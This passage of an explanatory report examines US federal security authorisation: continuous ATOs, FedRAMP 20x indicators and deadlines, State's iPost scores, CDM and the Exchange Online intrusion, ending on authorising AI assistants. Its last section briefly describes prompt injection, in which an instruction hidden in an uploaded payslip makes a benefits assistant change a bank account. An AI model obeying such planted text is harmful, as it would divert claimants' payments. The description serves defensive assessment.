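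The official relies on a dashboard with a few measures. For vulnerabilities, CMS multiplies a base score by one factor for the system's environment and another for how likely attackers are to exploit the weaknesses. The limit is 6,000. With invented figures, a base score of 2,500, an environment factor of 1.5 and an exploit factor of 1.5 give 5,625, which is acceptable. If criminals start using the same weaknesses and the exploit factor rises to 2, the score becomes 7,500, which is over the limit even though nobody has changed the system. A package written the year before would not show this.

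Another measure assigns points to each known weakness the team has not yet fixed: 45 for critical, 30 for high, 15 for moderate and 10 for low. Three moderate weaknesses count the same as one critical weakness, so an official who looked only at the total could confuse a system that has a few poorly configured settings with one that an attacker could take over.

CMS responds in four stages. At green, the system operates as normal. At yellow, the team must follow a formal repair plan, and at red, the team answers to senior executives. At black, the agency ends the authorisation and retires the system, and the team must go through the approval process for a new one. Leaders can skip stages after a serious incident. People still do much of the monitoring, since the agency lists automatic alerts for breached limits as a future improvement.

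The final penalty is much harsher than the Pentagon's, which leaves the old ATO in place, so it may be harder to use. An official who must choose between a risky claims system and none at all has a strong motive to leave the system at red. The personnel office made a similar choice in 2014 when it kept its unauthorised systems running.

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence replaced accreditation, its form of security sign-off, with an approach called Secure by Design. This moved responsibility for a system's cyber risk to the project team and the programme's senior owner, who manage it from the first design until the system's retirement. They know the system better than a distant official who handles hundreds of systems. But they are also responsible for delivering it on time, which can conflict with managing its security risk. The United States kept a separate authorising official largely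 because of that conflict.

### Newcomers still have to get in

A cATO does little for a company that has never had an ATO. As Carroll points out, the Pentagon's reforms sped up updates to authorised systems but left the first authorisation as hard as before. Both the Pentagon and CMS limit continuous authorisation to systems that already hold an ATO, so a newcomer must complete the slow process first.

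Carroll believes newcomers lose most of their time in the early steps, such as finding the right official. Automated scans do not shorten these steps. Her breakdown of the timeline is based on practitioners' accounts rather than measurements, but the entry rules support the main point on their own.

A small company can partly avoid this problem by building its product to run on a platform that already has a cATO. The platform's operator can then release the product through the approved pipeline. DoD's criteria allow this because they let a factory deploy new software within its boundary if the software meets the agreed limits. This approach works best for cloud applications packaged in containers. A start-up whose software runs on a drone may have no suitable platform to join. FedRAMP 20x aims to speed up first authorisations, but it covers only unclassified cloud services.

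The new deadlines might help the same start-up's cloud products, depending on when they start to run. Authorising officials now count time from when they receive a complete package. If the new deadlines work the same way, they will not cover the months the company spent looking for an official.

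## What does FedRAMP 20x ask for in place of written descriptions?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses each commercial cloud service once for the whole US government. It started in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* explains that each agency's authorising official uses the assessment to make a separate decision. In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its own approval from "authorisation" to "certification", which makes it easier to distinguish from an agency's decision.

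FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorisations under its older process had been taking more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed that process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a new approach that became FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP calls the older process Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue, and for now runs both.

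### Controls and indicators

On the Rev5 route, a provider works through NIST's catalogue and explains in a security plan how it meets each control. FedRAMP's 2023 lists contained 156 controls for low-impact services, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. FedRAMP has since revised the lists.

On the 20x route, the provider has to show, and keep showing, that a set of Key Security Indicators (KSIs) is true. Each KSI is a short statement of a security outcome. In May 2026 FedRAMP cut the number of KSIs from 60 to 46, mostly by reclassifying or merging them. Ten that described duties, such as keeping an inbox for FedRAMP's messages, became ordinary rules. Four KSIs on training became one, and a KSI on phishing-resistant login merged with another. The preview edition of FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) warned companies not to assume from the short list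 that there are few rules, because more than 150 others also apply.

FedRAMP sorts services into four certification classes. Class A is new. The other three correspond to the old impact levels, according to the assessment firm Schellman.

| Class | Former impact level | Longest gap between checks of machine-based parts under 20x | Automated methods for each KSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 month (recommended) | Optional |
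| B | Low | 7 days | At least 1 (recommended) |
| C | Moderate | 3 days | At least 2 |
| D | High | Not yet set | At least 4 |

Class A is an entry level that requires applicants to address only seven KSIs. They must also have passed another security review, such as the commercial audit SOC 2 Type II, within the past 12 months. Class D is for services that an agency's mission depends on. FedRAMP was still preparing a 20x pilot for Class D in late 2026, so those services had to use Rev5.

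### One indicator, from statement to report

Suppose the benefits agency keeps claimants' payslips with a storage company that holds a 20x certification at Class C. The example is invented, but the rules are FedRAMP's. Under one KSI, "Adopting Passwordless Methods", the company's staff should log in without passwords or, where that is not feasible, with a strong password and a second factor that resists phishing.

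The company first writes a short summary saying that every administrator logs in with a hardware security key and that software checks this each night. At Class C it needs at least two automated methods for the KSI, so its engineers write two scripts. One reads the settings of every account and lists any that accept a password alone. The other tries to log in to a test account with the correct password and no key, and passes if the system refuses. FedRAMP would allow three days between runs.

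One night the first script finds that an account an engineer created for a data transfer requires only a password. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires the company to treat this as a vulnerability, as it would a flaw in its software. The company would also have to treat a crash of the script as a vulnerability, so it cannot count a missing result as a pass.

Staff then have between 2 and 14 days to evaluate the problem, depending on the class, according to Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement*. They consider whether attackers can reach the account from the internet, whether attackers could probably exploit it, and how badly agencies could be harmed, on a scale up to 5. In this case the first two answers are yes and the harm is rated 4, so a Class C provider should reduce the danger within 4 days. If the engineers restrict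 the account to the company's internal network, the limit for the remaining danger is 8 days. FedRAMP calls this step "mitigation" and uses "remediation" only for removing the weakness altogether, which the engineers do by deleting the account.

The time limits range from 12 hours, for the most dangerous vulnerabilities in a Class D service, to 192 days for the least pressing. All of them are recommendations, which FedRAMP words with "should". A provider may depart from them for a good reason, but it must weigh the consequences and document its decision.

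Finally, the company reports the vulnerability's status to "all necessary parties", as FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires. The failure also appears in the company's published history for the KSI, because a Class C provider must supply daily figures going back up to a year. The agency's authorising official can therefore see how long the account stayed open. With only a yearly assessment, people outside the company might never have known about the open account.

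Neither script would catch the help-desk trick described earlier, in which a caller poses as a member of staff.

### Evidence that software can read

The storage company's nightly results are useful to an agency only if the agency's software can read them. Evidence is machine-readable when each fact is in a labelled field that a program can find and compare. This is difficult to do with facts in a PDF paragraph, and harder with facts in a screenshot.

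NIST publishes a format for this purpose, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It has separate layouts for a catalogue of controls, a security plan, an assessment plan, the assessment results and the plan of action and milestones. Because each control keeps the same identifier in all of them, a program can connect a control's entry in the security plan with its test and any weakness the test found. An agency with 40 systems could find which ones rely on a failed control without opening 40 documents.

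A security plan in OSCAL can still contain the same paragraph that the provider would have typed into a word processor. A program can find the sentence about second factors by its label, but it can't verify the sentence unless somebody connects it to a check of the accounts, as the storage company did with its scripts.

FedRAMP designed its own templates, or schemas, for its 2026 rules in JSON, a common text format for data. Its certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026) describe them as "lightweight and flexible", setting a minimum that providers can add to. FedRAMP also publishes the rules themselves in machine-readable form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that the rules used to be spread across long guidance documents and lists of frequently asked questions, and that only the machine-readable version is now authoritative.

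### What survived the pilot

FedRAMP ran pilots of 20x before it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026. Descriptions of 20x often rely on the pilot rules, some of which no longer apply.

The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* set the intervals for checking KSIs. Providers had to check machine-based resources, such as servers and user accounts, every 7 days for Low services and every 3 days for Moderate ones. They had to check everything else, such as staff procedures, every three months. These intervals have not changed, but Low and Moderate are now called Class B and Class C. FedRAMP has also extended the three-month check to Rev5 services. Rev5 services in Classes C and D must now also check their machine-based resources every month.

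FedRAMP has relaxed its ban on screenshots. In the pilot, assessors could not rely on screenshots, copies of settings or other static output, except to judge the process that produced them. The ban had a good reason: a screenshot shows one setting at one moment, which the provider chooses. In the 2026 rules, an explanatory note instead tells assessors to examine the measures themselves and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". Relying on a screenshot for a minor point is no longer flatly prohibited, but an assessor who looked only at documentation and screenshots would still fail in the duty to verify.

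FedRAMP also changed its plan for repeat assessments. In 2025, *RFC-0017 Persistent Validation and Assessment Standard* proposed that an assessor return to a Moderate service every nine months and look only at significant changes since the last visit. The final rules allow a year between visits but require the assessor to cover every KSI each time. This is slower, but it gives the assessor a chance to find a problem that the provider never recorded as a change.

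### The firewall example

FedRAMP's assessment rules, *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), require the provider to show separately that a measure is in place and that it is effective. In FedRAMP's example, the documents say that firewall rules block certain network traffic. The provider verifies that those rules exist and gives the assessor the evidence, preferably by showing how it installs them from a master copy. The provider then validates that the firewall is actually blocking traffic, for example with figures on how much it blocks and how much it lets through.

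The assessor has to repeat both checks, which means reading the underlying code where appropriate, talking to the provider's engineers about their decisions, and doing independent research to test what they say.

FedRAMP suggests figures on blocked traffic as evidence of effectiveness, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A firewall on the public internet blocks thousands of connections a day, and it would still do so if an engineer had left open one route to the payslips. A better test is to try the forbidden route and see whether the connection fails. FedRAMP's rules allow this test and give the figures only as an example, but a provider looking for the least work could submit the figures alone.

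FedRAMP does not use its own terms consistently either. In the assessment rules, verification means showing that a measure is in place. In the rules for the document that replaces the security plan, verification means showing that a measure is appropriate, and validation covers whether it is in place and whether it works. A provider that follows both sets of rules will have to explain which meaning it is using.

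### The documents that remain

The Security Decision Record replaces the security plan, and the provider keeps it up to date throughout the life of the service. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to explain, for each applicable rule, how it follows the rule, or why it does not and what risk that leaves for customers. The provider also includes its own verification and validation, the independent assessor's verification and validation, and any reply to the assessor. For every Key Security Indicator (KSI), the provider also summarises the measures, how often it repeats them and whether the automation is good enough.

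With 46 KSIs and more than 150 rules, a record could have about 200 entries, although some rules will not apply to every provider. Providers could therefore still have a lot to write, even though 20x is meant to replace written descriptions. A Rev5 provider has to write more, because it also needs an entry for each control.

FedRAMP treats a control statement as a vulnerability from the day it becomes out of date, and the provider must find and fix it like any other vulnerability. This is the important difference from a traditional package, in which a false statement could remain uncorrected until the next renewal.

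Someone still has to notice when a statement goes out of date, however, because FedRAMP only recommends automated checks for the entries on its general rules. The duty also applies only to outdated statements, so it would not have covered an omission like Microsoft's, and a script cannot test a statement that was never written.

Alongside the record, the provider submits a short overview of the service and a sample of its quarterly report. FedRAMP no longer asks for a separate assessment plan or report, because the assessor's findings go into the record and the overview. When the provider applies, its package must show the state of the service within the previous seven days, and the independent assessment must be no more than three months old. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, an assessor may limit the review to what has changed.

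After certification, the provider sends agencies an Ongoing Certification Report every three months, whereas FedRAMP used to expect monthly submissions. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) lists the report's contents, including major changes, changes planned for the next quarter, vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept, and security incidents with the lessons learned. Agencies now receive this general report less often even though providers test their systems more frequently, so an official who wants to know about a login check that failed last week has to look at the record or the vulnerability reports.

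Outsiders still review services periodically, too. For Rev5 services, FedRAMP lists the controls that an assessor must examine every year and allows three years for the rest. It calls the three-year limit "a ceiling and not a floor" and recommends covering all the controls every year.

FedRAMP has already relaxed one of the record's requirements. In the July text, one rule required Class B providers to publish a history of their KSI results, while another only recommended it. In October FedRAMP removed the duplication and kept only the recommendation. The current edition of FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) describes that update as "typos and convenience only".

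### The December deadline

On 10 June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can give binding security orders to civilian agencies, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to CISA's summary (2026), agencies are to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. The risk depends on whether the flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already known to use it, whether they could automate the attack, and how much technical damage they could do. Agencies must start following the new timelines by 7 December 2026.

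The directive does not bind contractors directly. But agencies must review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The directive affects cloud providers mainly through FedRAMP.

FedRAMP had planned to make its own vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date to 7 December 2026 for both Rev5 and 20x services. A provider that misses that date can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will tell every agency about the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. FedRAMP also called the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers run "insufficient".

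Rev5 providers had expected a gentler transition. Lunato and Hughes, from the vendor Knox Systems and the cybersecurity firm Resilient Cyber, noted that FedRAMP had promised to make this change "slowly and gently". FedRAMP replied that CISA would not accept slow adoption, and that a provider without the new process could not give agencies the assurance the directive requires. In November FedRAMP announced that it would ask providers about their progress.

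The other dates come from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. The January deadline has exceptions. Existing Rev5 services have until 1 August 2027 to adopt the Security Decision Record, and for many other rules a provider may wait until its first assessment that starts after the deadline. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status to end altogether by the end of 2028.

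FedRAMP began taking full 20x applications for Classes B and C on 31 August 2026 and announced the first full Class C certification about nine weeks later, on 2 November (FedRAMP, 2026). This compares well with the year or more that Rev5 took, but it is one company's result, and the nine weeks do not include the time the company spent preparing.

### Objections and replies

FedRAMP conceded in its 2025 proposal that persistent validation creates "an additional burden" for providers. It argued that the work would also be valuable to the provider's own business, and that companies could build it into their commercial services without running a separate version for the government. FedRAMP gave no figures. The argument is more convincing for a company that already tests its software automatically than for one that would have to start from nothing.

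Assessors and advisers have complained about the amount of change. Schellman warned clients that the package format, the vocabulary and the handling of vulnerabilities were all changing at once, and advised them to run the transition as a single project. On a podcast, staff of the security firm InfusionPoints said FedRAMP's one-word labels for its deadlines were confusing, and in September FedRAMP replaced them with longer ones. After another comment, FedRAMP changed a grace period so that the rules could not change during an assessment.

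As Carroll noted, agencies complained mainly about the cost of sponsoring services on the old route. A Rev5 provider normally needs a sponsoring agency that has already issued its own ATO. A 20x provider applies directly to FedRAMP, so no agency has to pay to be the first to authorise the service. But each agency now needs staff who can interpret pass rates and test methods as well as security plans.

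*Navigating FedRAMP 20x and the continuous compliance imperative*, a February 2026 opinion article in Nextgov, complained of "a lack of official measurable standards". This objection, about what the KSIs measure, matters most for the choice between documents and monitoring. The Consolidated Rules partly answer it by setting intervals and a minimum number of automated methods, but they still leave the provider to design the tests. The 2025 proposal would have required clear pass/fail criteria for every KSI, but FedRAMP left them out of the final list of what the Security Decision Record must say about a KSI. One storage company might test the login on every account while another tests a sample of ten, and both could report that they had passed.

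FedRAMP argues in its defence that providers build their services differently, so the method that suits one may not suit another. It has also suggested that competition will help. In the pilot version of its *Vulnerability Detection and Response*, it planned to score services automatically from their machine-readable data, so that agencies could choose stronger providers for more sensitive work. The scores would be fair only if FedRAMP accounted for how hard each provider's tests are. Otherwise a company that passes 99 per cent of easy tests would look safer than one that passes 90 per cent of difficult ones.

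## Has continuous monitoring made authorised systems more secure?

Continuous monitoring might help the benefits agency approve the claims service sooner, learn more about its weaknesses, and lose fewer payments to thieves. An agency can get one of these benefits without the others, though advocates often treat them as one. A service that officials approved in two months may be as easy to steal from as one that took them a year, and a team can keep a complete list of weaknesses without fixing any of them.

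Carroll could not measure how any reform affected the speed of authorisation because she found no figures for how long it used to take. There is better evidence on what agencies learned from monitoring. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined two large monitoring programmes and found that agencies had learned a good deal about their computers, but that some of the data was missing or wrong. GAO did not compare breaches before and after monitoring began, so its audits do not show whether monitoring made agencies safer.

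### How iPost scored an embassy

In the first five years of the old FISMA, Congress gave the State Department four Fs and a D-minus for security. At a 2009 U.S. Senate hearing, John Streufert, the department's chief information security officer, said it had meanwhile spent $133 million over six years accrediting 150 major systems, or about $148,000 per system per year. The resulting reports ran to 95,000 pages, at roughly $1,400 a page. Streufert thought they were very accurate but went out of date within days.

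The State Department built iPost to show local managers the problems that only they could fix. The software collected data on the Windows computers attached to the department's main unclassified network, in the United States and at more than 260 posts abroad. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) lists the ten things iPost scored, and a higher score meant more risk.

| What iPost scored | Points in August 2010 |
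|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | Up to 10 each |
| Missing patches | 3 (low risk) to 10 (critical) each |
| Wrong security settings | Under 0.01 to over 4 each, as State's documents disagreed |
| Old anti-virus files | 6 a day after six days' grace |
| Missing or unapproved versions of standard software | 5 each |
| User passwords older than 60 days | 1 a day |
| Computer account passwords older than 35 days | 1 a day |
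| Management software that fails to report properly | 100, plus 10 a day |
| No vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further week |
| No settings scan for 30 days | 5, plus 1 for each further 15 days |

Vulnerabilities already had a standard severity rating from 0 to 10. State cubed each rating, divided the result by 100, and added up the scores. With simple addition, two vulnerabilities rated 4 would count as much as one rated 8, even though the 8 is far more dangerous. With State's formula, the two 4s total 1.28 points and the 8 scores 5.12.

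Suppose an embassy computer has a vulnerability rated 8, lacks two critical patches and has an anti-virus file three days past the grace period. The vulnerability adds 5.12 points, the missing patches add 20 and the old anti-virus file adds 18, for a score of about 43. iPost averaged the scores of all the computers at a site, so that a large embassy would not look worse than a small consulate just because it had more computers. It then converted the average into a grade from A+ to F. At first, any site that averaged 40 points or less earned an A+.

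That was a low standard, since 40 points equals four of the worst possible vulnerabilities on every computer. State admitted it was "hardly laudable". But it believed that managers who all started with Ds and Fs would never see any progress, and that they would start competing once they saw some. Senior managers received the grades every month, and a site that stayed at C-minus or below for three months was supposed to get a warning letter.

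### A 90 per cent fall in the score

iPost became famous for its first-year results. Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, told a House subcommittee that measured risk had fallen by 89 per cent at domestic sites and nearly 90 per cent overseas in the year to July 2009. When the scores levelled off, State made each grade three times harder to earn, in stages, and by July 2010 it reported a total reduction of 93 per cent.

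Some of this probably made the network safer. State had hired people to try to break in, and Streufert told the U.S. Senate hearing that 80 per cent of their successful attacks used vulnerabilities already listed in the national database. iPost scored those vulnerabilities. GAO also credited the programme with helping staff to find and fix vulnerabilities faster.

But a 90 per cent fall in points does not mean a 90 per cent fall in the chance of a breach. An intruder may need only one unpatched computer to get in, and at the State Department could then have used other known weaknesses to move around the network. If an embassy had 200 unpatched computers and patched 180 of them, the remaining 20 might still be enough to let an intruder in.

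Some scores also changed without anybody fixing anything. In March 2009, embassy managers complained that they were losing marks for an outdated version of Java that came with software headquarters required them to use. State transferred the points to the headquarters executive responsible for the software and recorded a 250-point drop in risk for the embassies. The transfer was fair to the managers, but the old Java was still on their computers. The transfer took place during the year of the 90 per cent fall, but State did not give the total needed to work out how much it contributed. State also adjusted scores when it changed to a scanner that rated vulnerabilities differently. For these reasons, GAO warned officials not to assume that a lower score meant less risk.

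Meanwhile, reported attacks rose from 2,100 in the 2008 fiscal year to 3,085 in 2009 (Route Fifty, 2009), and State told GAO that it had recorded more than 3,000 in the first six months of 2010. State counted the tickets that staff opened after an incident. These figures do not show that iPost failed, because they depend on how many attackers tried and how many attempts the staff noticed, as well as on how well the defences worked. A count of successful intrusions would be more useful, but neither State nor GAO gave one.

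### What the score left out

iPost covered Windows computers only. The same network had about 5,000 routers and switches, as well as firewalls, databases and mainframes, and none of them affected a site's grade. Nor did physical security or the vetting of staff. State had started with whatever its existing tools could already measure, which is how it got the programme running quickly and with little money. GAO accepted that reason but found no documents showing that the department had since reviewed whether these were the right things to monitor.

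The scans also missed many of the computers they were meant to cover. State had scheduled a weekly vulnerability scan of every Windows computer. GAO checked 15 sites over eight weeks in the summer of 2010, or 120 weekly scans. Only 7 per cent of the scans reached every computer at the site, and 28 per cent reached fewer than 40 per cent of the site's computers. At ten sites, the scanner checked no computers in at least one week. Some machines were switched off at the time, and others had network addresses outside the range that the scanner searched. The total number of computers also varied between iPost reports, from about 84,000 to 121,000.

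A missed scan could improve a site's score. Suppose a computer has four of the worst vulnerabilities, worth 40 points, and the scanner stops reaching it. iPost kept the old results for a while, then deleted them and added penalty points for the missed scans. If its management software kept reporting normally, the computer's score could drop from 40 to little more than 5. The penalty grew by one point a week, so the score would take about 35 weeks to return to 40. State had introduced the penalty to account for unknown risks, but set it too low to do so.

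GAO's other main objection was to how State assigned points. State could not show how far it had considered which attacks its network faced, how likely they were or how much harm they would do. A password 60 days overdue for a change counted 60 points against a site, six times as many as a missing critical patch.

The State Department rejected GAO's finding that iPost gave an incomplete view of risk, and replied that covering every area was "impossible and impracticable". GAO answered that it had not asked for full coverage, but wanted officials to know what the iPost score excluded.

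GAO also wanted State to enter iPost's results in the network's security plan, assessment report and plan of action and milestones. State refused, and elsewhere in its reply argued that written reports could not keep up with 150 to 200 significant software changes a week. That argument did not address GAO's concern about the exceptions State had granted, some for a year or more, because no plan of action recorded when State would fix the weaknesses they covered.

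### The same idea across the government

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew on State's work when it designed a monitoring model for other agencies. It then set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme. CISA runs the programme, which supplies civilian agencies with tools that list their hardware and software, check settings and look for known vulnerabilities. The results appear on each agency's own dashboard, and a federal dashboard draws on them. In 2020 DHS estimated that the programme would cost $10.9 billion through 2031.

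GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) examined the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. GAO sorted agencies into three groups by size and picked the agency in each group that had got furthest in acquiring the tools. It warned that the results do not apply to the government as a whole. Still, choosing these agencies should, if anything, have favoured the programme, because they had had the best chance to get the tools working.

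All three agencies reported better tracking of their hardware, including devices they had not known were on their networks. Their tools also detected new hardware as it connected. But none of the agencies had implemented all the main requirements. At one, the tools had assigned at least two identifiers to about 40 per cent of the devices in one part of its network.

Duplicates matter because almost every other figure depends on the number of devices. Suppose 90 of an agency's 1,000 computers lack an important patch, a rate of 9 per cent. If 400 of the patched computers appear twice, the dashboard shows 1,400 computers and a rate of 6.4 per cent. DHS compares agencies using its own risk score, AWARE, and GAO concluded that the duplicates would make that score inaccurate too.

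The tools also have to record which authorised system each device belongs to. The aviation agency had linked most of its hardware to six of the roughly 200 systems in its inventory. The health service had recorded no links in the tools, although it kept the information in other documents. Without that link, an official could see that a server was vulnerable but not whether it ran a public website or a patient database. The Small Business Administration had not installed the software-tracking tools, because they made its computers crash.

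Five years later, DHS had carried out all six of GAO's recommendations to it, and only the health service still had work to do on its own. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) looked at 23 large civilian agencies and judged that CDM was meeting two of its four goals: making agencies less exposed to known weaknesses and helping them respond to incidents. It was only partly meeting the other two, giving the government a clearer view of its security and simplifying reporting under FISMA.

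The evidence for the first two goals came largely from the tools and services CDM supplied and from a survey of the people using them. Officials at 22 of the 23 agencies said the programme had helped reduce their exposure, and those at 14 said it had improved their response to incidents. Officials who use a tool every day are well placed to know whether it helps, but they also have reasons to speak well of a programme that supplies the tools cheaply and pays for their installation. Data on how many known weaknesses agencies had, and how long they left them open, would have been a firmer basis for saying the first goal had been met.

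The survey also showed that, after more than a decade, 21 agencies had not fully set up CDM's network security and data protection parts, and several were waiting for guidance from CISA. Four agencies said CDM had helped to automate their FISMA reports, but seven said staff had to correct errors in the data by hand.

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, a FedRAMP-authorised Microsoft service that many federal agencies use. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, the hackers reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

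The hackers got in by forging the digital tokens that show a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's systems allowed the same key to open government and business mailboxes. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June. Its security staff had written a rule that raised an alert when somebody read mailboxes in an unusual way. The department told Microsoft the next day. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft at the time supplied only to customers on a more expensive licence, so an agency on a cheaper licence could not have run the same check.

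The case is strong evidence that customers should monitor the authorised services they use, even when the provider already does. State's alert ended an intrusion that might have gone on for months, but the hackers had already been reading mail for weeks.

This intrusion is much weaker evidence for the kind of monitoring that iPost and CDM mostly do. The hackers would still have got in if every computer at State had had a perfect score, because the weakness was in Microsoft's systems. State's rule flagged suspicious behaviour, whichever weakness the intruder had used.

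However, a simple automated check at Microsoft might have prevented the theft. The company had been replacing these keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the process caused an outage, and it had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active. A script that listed every key more than a year old would have found this one. An assessor who asked to see when Microsoft had last replaced its keys could also have found it. Either way, someone would first have had to think to check the keys.

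The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. But one well-documented case cannot show how often monitoring succeeds, and this one is well known partly because an alert worked. It cannot be compared with intrusions that nobody noticed, because there are no reports on them.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

To find out whether monitoring reduces breaches, researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. The State Department introduced iPost department-wide and compared its scores with its own earlier scores. Over the same period, attackers changed their methods, suppliers released new patches and staff became better at noticing incidents. Without similar offices that kept working the old way, researchers cannot separate the effect of iPost from the effects of these other changes.

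Comparing agencies that monitor continuously with agencies that do not would be misleading, because more capable agencies tend to automate first. The entry rules for continuous authorisation add to this bias, since the Pentagon accepts only teams with no serious open findings. Suppose an agency has 100 systems. The best-run 20 each have a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, and the rest each have a 5 per cent chance. If the agency moves those 20 to continuous authorisation, their expected breach rate will be a fifth of the others' even if the new method has no effect.

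Another weakness of scores is that they change what people work on. One State official told GAO that he used his site's letter grade to decide what to do next. If it was below an A, he fixed the vulnerabilities in iPost; otherwise he could turn to other work. That is sensible if the grade covers the main dangers. State's grade left out routers, so a manager could earn an A while a router gave attackers an easy way in. The grade would rise even if the manager had taken time away from the routers to improve it.

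The same influence can be useful when the people setting the points understand the threat. After hackers attacked Google through flaws in Internet Explorer, State suspended its usual ten-point limit and gave the missing patch a special rating, so that staff would install it quickly on 94,200 workstations. In GAO's survey of State's sites, 32 of the 40 people who replied said that scoring each vulnerability was very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first, and 22 said the same about ranking their site against others. The replies suggest that staff valued the vulnerability scores more than the site rankings, though GAO did not choose a representative sample and little more than half of the eligible sites answered.

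DHS could have run a better test by bringing agencies into CDM at different times, in random order, and hiring the same outside testers to attack a sample of systems at each agency before and after it joined. If the testers had also attacked equipment that the tools did not scan, the results would have shown whether staff had neglected it to improve their scores. Much of this work would not have been new, because agencies already pay for penetration tests and yearly independent evaluations. Randomising the order would have been harder, because agencies placed late in the order would have had to wait for tools that their officials believed they needed.

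## What does an authorisation cover when the system contains an AI model?

Suppose the benefits agency adds an assistant to its claims service, so that claimants can type questions and get answers at any hour. To build it, the agency rents a commercial language model from a cloud supplier. The model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies.

The assistant's authorisation package looks much like the one for the rest of the service. Claimants log in with a second factor. The service encrypts their messages and logs every conversation, and the supplier runs the model in a cloud with FedRAMP certification. An assessor tests all of this, and the official signs the authorisation.

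A claimant then asks the assistant whether she can keep her benefit if she takes a job for eight hours a week. Under this invented agency's rules she can, but the assistant tells her that any paid work ends a claim, so she turns the job down. The controls all worked, since the right person logged in, nobody intercepted the reply, and the log recorded it accurately. The authorisation package was also accurate, because it contained no claim about whether the assistant's answers would be right.

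The consequences can be worse once the assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can use other software, for example to change a record. Suppose the agency gives it an account that can update claimants' details. A claimant sends her husband's new bank account number to update his claim, but the assistant enters it on hers. The access control allowed the change because the assistant's account had permission to change bank details. Nobody had tested whether the assistant would use that permission only as the agency intended.

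America.gov, a US federal portal launched in September 2026, uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about public services. Its operators plan to add transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in the year, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Some model behaviour is clearly a security matter. For example, a thief could hide an instruction in an uploaded payslip that makes the assistant change a bank account. An assessor who knew about this attack, called prompt injection, would test for it. An authorising official can also demand evidence that the assistant's answers are correct, but the standard controls do not prompt anyone to ask for it.

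### What can change while the authorisation stays valid

Even if the agency tested the answers thoroughly before launch, they could get worse later for at least five reasons.

| What changes | Example in the claims service | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one | Most answers improve, but those on disability rules get worse |
| System prompt (the agency's standing instructions to the model) | A manager adds "keep answers under 50 words" | The assistant leaves out exceptions |
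| Connected tools | The team lets the assistant cancel appointments as well as book them | A misunderstanding costs a claimant an interview |
| Retrieved data (documents the software looks up for each question) | Benefit rates rise, but an old leaflet stays in the folder | The assistant quotes last year's rate |
| Users | The agency opens the assistant to people caring for a relative | They ask questions that nobody tested |

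Any of these changes reopens the authorisation if it counts as significant, which for NIST means likely to affect security or privacy. A new tool probably qualifies because it gives the assistant more permissions, while a limit on the length of answers probably does not. A new model version may or may not qualify. Carroll complains that the term is too imprecise to settle such cases, which leaves teams to choose between releasing an update based on their own interpretation and waiting months for a review.

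Authorising a pipeline would let most of these changes through sooner. The pipeline's scans look for flawed components and dangerous code, and a sentence added to a system prompt contains neither. The team could add a test that asks the assistant several hundred benefit questions and blocks the release if too many answers are wrong. Someone who knows the benefit rules would first have to write the questions and agree the right answers.

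### Documents that do not fit a model

Assessors are used to asking for evidence that an AI team may be unable to give. Carroll illustrates this with an invented project to buy a swarm of AI-controlled drones. The assessor has never worked on AI, and some of the standard compliance documents are "meaningless or impossible to generate" because of how the model works. The two sides spend weeks rewriting documents until the assessor can accept them, even though the engineers aren't hiding anything.

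Carroll does not list the documents or count how often this happens, so the scene is an informed illustration rather than a finding, but the problem is plausible. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line of code that stops a payment above a certain limit. A language model's replies depend on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the rule on part-time work among them, so the team can only show how the model answered in tests.

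Other parts of the package still apply. The agency can record which model version it uses, who may edit the system prompt and what the assistant's account may do, and a script can check all three. But in Carroll's view, the expertise needed to assess a model's training data and decision boundaries has nothing in common with the skill of completing an RMF package.

### What American rules ask for

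Four sets of US rules deal with parts of the problem.

| Rules | What they ask for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
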